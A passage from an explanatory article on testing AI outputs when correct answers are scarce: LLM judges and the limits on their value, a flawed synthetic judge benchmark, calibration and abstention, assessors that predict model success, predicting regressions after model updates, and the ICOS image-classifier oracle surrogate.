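so the judge can at most double the value of the labels. The condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. Such a judge is wrong at least as often as the model, so measuring the judge's errors takes nearly as much labelling as measuring the model's errors directly. The limit is almost reached by a judge that catches every error and wrongly flags an equal number of right outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, that judge multiplies the value of the labels by 1.9.

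High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If 95% of the outputs were correct, a judge that passed a random 95% of all outputs, without reading them, would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time and have the right pass rate. It would save no labels, because its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are wrong.

The theorem assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, labels for a random sample of outputs, and an estimate that is right on average. For judges that give a probability, Dorner and colleagues prove the same limit for the standard correction method. The limit rises when the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, its verdicts could make each label as useful as up to four labels without the judge. A judge can be better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than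 producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

In their experiments with 2024 models and pass-or-fail verdicts, the multiplier stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the MMLU knowledge test, it was often far below two. The theorem also applies to newer models and to human judges. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they assess, their verdicts can at most double the effective number of expert labels.

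### When the judge's own test is faulty

To measure t and f, testers need outputs known to be right or wrong. Many create them by asking a language model to write a false answer for each true one. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how this went wrong in a test of three judges. The judges had to choose which of two Turkish answers was faithful to a source text. One judge, GLM, chose correctly for only 64% of 500 pairs, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

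The 32-point gap seemed reliable because it had already appeared in a first sample of 50 pairs. Ballı attributed it to the judge probably having seen little Turkish in training. In a controlled experiment, GLM chose correctly for 61% of pairs when DeepSeek had written the false answers and for 100% when Gemini had written them. Ballı interpreted this as an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the false answers.

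Then Ballı read the answers. The program limited the judges to five tokens, or pieces of text, which is enough to answer "A" or "B", but it mistakenly applied the same limit when DeepSeek wrote the false answers. About 81% of these were the start of a phrase such as "Of course", 12% were identical to the true answer, and the rest were other fragments. With the limit corrected, GLM's score on this task rose from 61% to 100%.

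The same fault distorted a real effect. When the Turkish answers were one or two words long, DeepSeek, acting as a judge, chose the version with a bullet point 43% of the time, so it seemed to prefer plain text. For answers of 16 words or more, it chose the bulleted version 81% of the time.

Larger samples and replications couldn't reveal the fault because they used the same broken items. Ballı contrasts these items with false answers made by a rule, such as changing the first number in a true sentence. To test this, Ballı took 50 sentences and deliberately skipped the change in 20 of them. Comparing each "false" sentence with its original identified all 20, without a person or a model reading anything. The comparison is a partial oracle because it shows that the text changed, but not that the new text is false. Ballı also concedes that rule-made errors can look unnatural and cover only the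 kinds of mistake that someone thought of.

When a model has to write the false answers, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each source before calculating anything. If 30% are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. Scoring a judge may require another model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which studies what evidence a judge needs, used a small language model to decide whether a judge had flagged the right passage. No person audited those decisions, and the paper advises readers to give more weight to the results that don't depend on them.

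### Where judges are useful

The strongest argument for judge models is that the alternative is often no check at all. Programs can't easily grade open-ended answers, and expert studies are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models' answers on business decisions, considers human evaluation the best method for such tasks. But it notes that different experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models is impractical once the original experts are unavailable. A judge model can assess every new version overnight. In one ranking task in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a leading model identified all the top items for about 42 cents.

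A judge can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a person who reads the 1,400 flagged ones will find 450 of the 500 errors, but would find only about 70 by reading 1,400 chosen at random. Because the person makes the final decision on each flagged output, false alarms take time to review but don't cause good outputs to be rejected.

Better evidence makes the judge's verdicts more reliable. With a trustworthy reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself. This may be why the grader made few errors on the physics benchmark UGPhysics. Small improvements matter a lot when errors are rare. If a reference answer reduced the example judge's false alarms from 10% to 1% of right outputs, the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong would rise from 32% to 83%.

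*Agent-as-a-Judge* covers judges that carry out explicit checks before they decide, such as running the code they are assessing or looking up a cited document. The tester can inspect a log of these checks if somebody disputes the verdict. However, the judge still selects the checks and can select unsuitable ones. Of the studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 38 reported checks that were missing or too weak to catch the faults they should, and 11 reported checks so strict that they rejected correct behaviour.

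## Predicting errors from confidence and past results

A tester who can't reliably tell whether an output is correct may still be able to estimate the probability that it is. The estimate can come from the model's own confidence or from a second model trained on the first one's past successes and failures.

### Confidence and calibration

On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence in its answer. For longer answers, testers often use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens,

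[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T] / T,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t after the tokens before it. Testers can also ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, cite a study which found that different ways of extracting confidence correlated poorly with each other and only partly indicated whether an answer was right.

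Confidence scores are calibrated if 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are right, and likewise for every other score. This is again an average, taken over all outputs with the same score, so it leaves open which of them are wrong. Suppose that a model is right on 90 of 100 inputs. All three of these predictors are perfectly calibrated:

| Predictor | Probabilities it gives | Brier score | AUROC |
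|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% to all 100 outputs | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 100% to 50 right outputs, 80% to the other 50 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Perfect | 100% to the 90 right outputs, 0% to the 10 wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, calculated as for the forecasts described earlier. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

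A constant predictor gives the model's overall accuracy as the probability that each answer is right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this prediction can't separate right answers from wrong ones and is calibrated only for inputs like those in the test set.

Among outputs with the same score, the model can also do much worse on one group, such as outputs for scans from an old scanner. A developer can check a group they suspect, but no method can guarantee finding every such group because of the limits on conditional coverage described earlier.

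### Declining to answer

A system can use these probabilities to abstain, which means withholding any output whose probability of being right is below a threshold. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into four calibrated groups: 400 with 99% confidence, 300 with 90%, 200 with 70% and 100 with 50%. The groups contain 4, 30, 60 and 50 errors, respectively.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Questions answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
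|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 94 | 10.4% | 50 |
| 90% | 700 | 34 | 4.9% | 190 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 1.0% | 460 |

The system withholds any answer whose probability of being right falls below the threshold. At 90%, it lets through 34 wrong answers and withholds 190 right ones. Raising the threshold to 99% catches 30 of those wrong answers but withholds another 270 right ones.

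Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise this trade-off as the largest share of questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate within a chosen tolerance. In the example, that share is 70% for a tolerance of either 5% or 10%, because accepting the next group would raise the error rate to 10.4%.

Predictability depends on both the model and the predictor. Judging models by predictability alone would favour one that always fails, because its failures are easy to predict. Average accuracy can also mislead. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving systems, one that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and one that does better on average but fails at random. They consider the less accurate system safer, because a person can take over at night.

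### Assessors

An assessor is a second model that learns to predict how well a first model will do on a given input. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, describe its training data as rows of the form

(xᵢ, mₛ, vᵢₛ),

where xᵢ is an input, mₛ describes a system (its size, for example), and vᵢₛ is the score of that system's output for that input. The tester calculates the score by comparing the output with the correct answer, so every row requires an oracle.

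Once trained, the assessor takes in a new input and a description of a system, and returns a predicted score. Unlike a judge model, it doesn't need the system's output, so a developer can use it before running the system. If it predicts a failure, the developer can reject the input or send it to a person or a stronger model. People find such predictions hard to make. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which participants barely beat random guessing at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed.

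When the score is simply 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, training usually minimises the average of

−[v log a(x) + (1 − v) log(1 − a(x))],

where a(x) is the assessor's predicted probability of success. A recent example is *IntroLM* (2026). If the model fails, a prediction of 99% costs the assessor 4.6 and a prediction of 60% costs it 0.9, so confident mistakes are the most expensive.

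An assessor can also predict the size of an error. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model estimates how much energy households use, and the company advises a customer only if the assessor predicts a small squared error. In experiments on tabular data, the researchers got good results by training the assessor on a measure that levels off for very large errors, instead of on squared error itself, and then converting its predictions back to squared errors. They suggest that extreme errors are largely random, so giving them less weight helps the assessor learn.

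### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors for 41 language models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For each model, they combined four ways of converting the question text into numbers with three simple classifiers, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor.

On new MMLU-Pro questions, most of the assessors did little better than chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so the best pairs of model and assessor could accept many questions at an error tolerance of 20%. The share they could accept fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not been trained on, and different pairs performed best there.

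One question concerned a Detroit shopkeeper who took cash to Canada without reporting it. The assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance of answering correctly, and it did. Unexpected successes like this one tended to be on very long questions, many about law or engineering. The unexpected failures were on short questions that often looked easy. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the assessor's estimates reasonable and attribute the unexpected failures to GPT-4o, which failed where nobody would expect it to.

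These assessors used only the wording of a question. Zhou and colleagues instead described each question by its demands, and wrote 18 scales for them, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and how unusual the question is. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to "5 or more". For example, the classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

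A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale and a question demands a 4, it will probably fail, and the gap suggests why. For the actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with an assessor that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words) and with a language model trained to predict success from the text. The table gives the average AUROC for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

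| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the language model did as well as the demand ratings, but training it took 300 hours of GPU time for each model, while training the random forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings were clearly the best of the three, and the word embeddings were slightly worse than chance. Even with an AUROC of 0.75, the wrong answer gets the higher probability in about a quarter of pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

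The drop was larger for reasoning models. AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. Current models are much stronger than o1, so their assessors would need even harder questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version published in *Nature*, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed. In the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

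### Predicting what an update will break

A developer who updates a model would like to know which right answers the new version will lose. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested whether they could predict these negative flips in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5
- Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3
- Llama 3 to Llama 3.1
- Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3
- Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2
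- Llama 2 to Llama 3, which they analysed separately because the new model is so much stronger

They used two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two in mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and two in programming (HumanEval and MBPP). Some of their signals came from a single version, such as its confidence. Others compared the two versions. For likelihood drift, for instance, both versions score the new model's answer, and the drift is

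average log-probability under the new model − average log-probability under the old model.

Sheng and Lu predicted flips from the new model's confidence alone, then checked whether adding another signal raised the AUROC. No signal was best across all tasks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 in the five main updates, and the other predictive signals rarely improved on it. On MATH, adding likelihood drift raised the AUROC by about 0.06 to 0.08 in three of those updates and by almost nothing in the other two. On HumanEval, its effect ranged from −0.11 to +0.22, but these figures are very uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several comparison signals seldom beat using the best one alone.

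They suggest that confidence works well for multiple choice because the answer is a single decision, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line.

These results assume that the developer already knows which questions the old model got right, which requires labels. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, which are not flips.

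A measure of how far the two versions' option probabilities differ had an even larger drop in AUROC. Its AUROC was 0.94 or higher on questions that the old model got right, because a new model that picks a different option on those questions must be wrong. When the old model's correctness was unknown, a changed answer could also be a correction, so the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In the Gemma update, likelihood-based comparison caught 29% of the flips on HumanEval and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, while confidence caught none. In the update to Qwen 2.5, confidence caught 40% of the flips on GSM8K, and a comparison signal caught 27%. Going back to the old model loses answers that only the new one gets right, and the comparison signal gave no net gain in two of the three cases. The researchers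 chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand might do worse.

### Judging images without labels

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, combined several sources of knowledge in a tool called ICOS. It gives a pass or fail verdict on each classification of an unlabelled image, using three sets of rules:

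- People write rules about where an image comes from. For example, a camera that points at a garden should never produce the label "airplane".
- Decision trees learn from the training data which pixel values go with which label.
- A random forest learns from labelled validation images which patterns in the classifier's output probabilities go with right answers.

The verdict is "fail" if a classification breaks any rule. Guerriero's group tested ICOS on 12 neural networks, three for each of four datasets, and compared it with a majority vote of the three networks:

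| Images | Errors caught by ICOS | Right answers flagged by ICOS | Errors caught by vote | Right answers flagged by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76–78% | about 0.8% | 36–50% | 0.2–0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61–69% | 22–29% | 36–43% | 3–4% |
| Ten ImageNet categories | 78–84% | 36–46% | 35–38% | 4–5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78–82% | 22–28% | 29–42% | 2–4% |

ICOS caught far more errors than the vote but raised many more false alarms, especially on photos. The three networks in the vote had learned from the same data, so they often made the same mistake and the vote did not catch it.

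The handwritten rules helped ICOS a lot. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Guerriero and colleagues assumed that the system had information on whether each image came from a source of animal pictures. For digits, they assumed it had information on which of three groups the digit belonged to, with 1, 4 and 7 forming one group. These assumptions are realistic only where the source of an image narrows down its content. Without the rules, ICOS caught just 13% of the errors on digits, though it caught 58% to 72% on the other datasets.

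Where such knowledge exists, it can catch errors that the training data would hide. The researchers swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, so that a network learned to label 2s as 7s and 7s as 2s. The rules caught this because 2 and 7 belong to different groups. ICOS did badly when they swapped 6 and 8, which belong to the same group.

ICOS is mainly meant to estimate a classifier's accuracy in use, and it can do this fairly well even when many of its verdicts on individual inputs are wrong. One CIFAR-10 network was wrong on about 30% of images. At the measured rates, ICOS would flag about 34% of images as errors, but about 45% of those flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 39% of the actual errors. The false alarms and missed errors nearly cancel in the total, but they still make the verdict on any one image unreliable.

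### When a predictor amounts to an oracle

A predictor that gave every right output a 100% chance of being right and every wrong output a 0% chance would be a test oracle, however it had learned to do so. For yes-or-no questions, building one would be as hard as building a model that never errs, because you could get every question right by running the original model and reversing each answer the predictor scored 0%.

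An assessor that uses only the input also cannot distinguish a model's right and wrong outputs for the same question. If the model answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, the best possible prediction is that every output has an 80% chance of being correct. The assessor can estimate the model's reliability on that question, but telling the outputs apart requires examining them.

Mistakes in the oracle that supplied a predictor's training data also affect its predictions. An assessor learns to predict whether the model's answer will match the label, so if 3% of the labels are wrong, it sometimes learns to treat a correct answer as an error or an error as correct. Collecting more results from the same labels doesn't correct this. After the model is updated, the old results also describe a version that is no longer in use.

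Assessors make mistakes, but so do labels, unit tests and judge models. An assessor also needs verdicts only during training and can then be applied to any number of new inputs, which is an advantage when those inputs resemble the training inputs. The results on new benchmarks show how much accuracy an assessor can lose when they don't, and measuring that loss requires new verdicts.

Using confidence scores to choose answers for human review is less demanding, as it is with judge models. In the example with 1,000 answers, checking the 300 least confident ones will find 110 of the 144 errors, compared with about 43 if the 300 are chosen at random. Reviewers should also check some of the other 700, or they won't notice if the confidence scores stop working. A random 100 of those should contain about five errors. If it contains 20, the scores are no longer reliable for the inputs.
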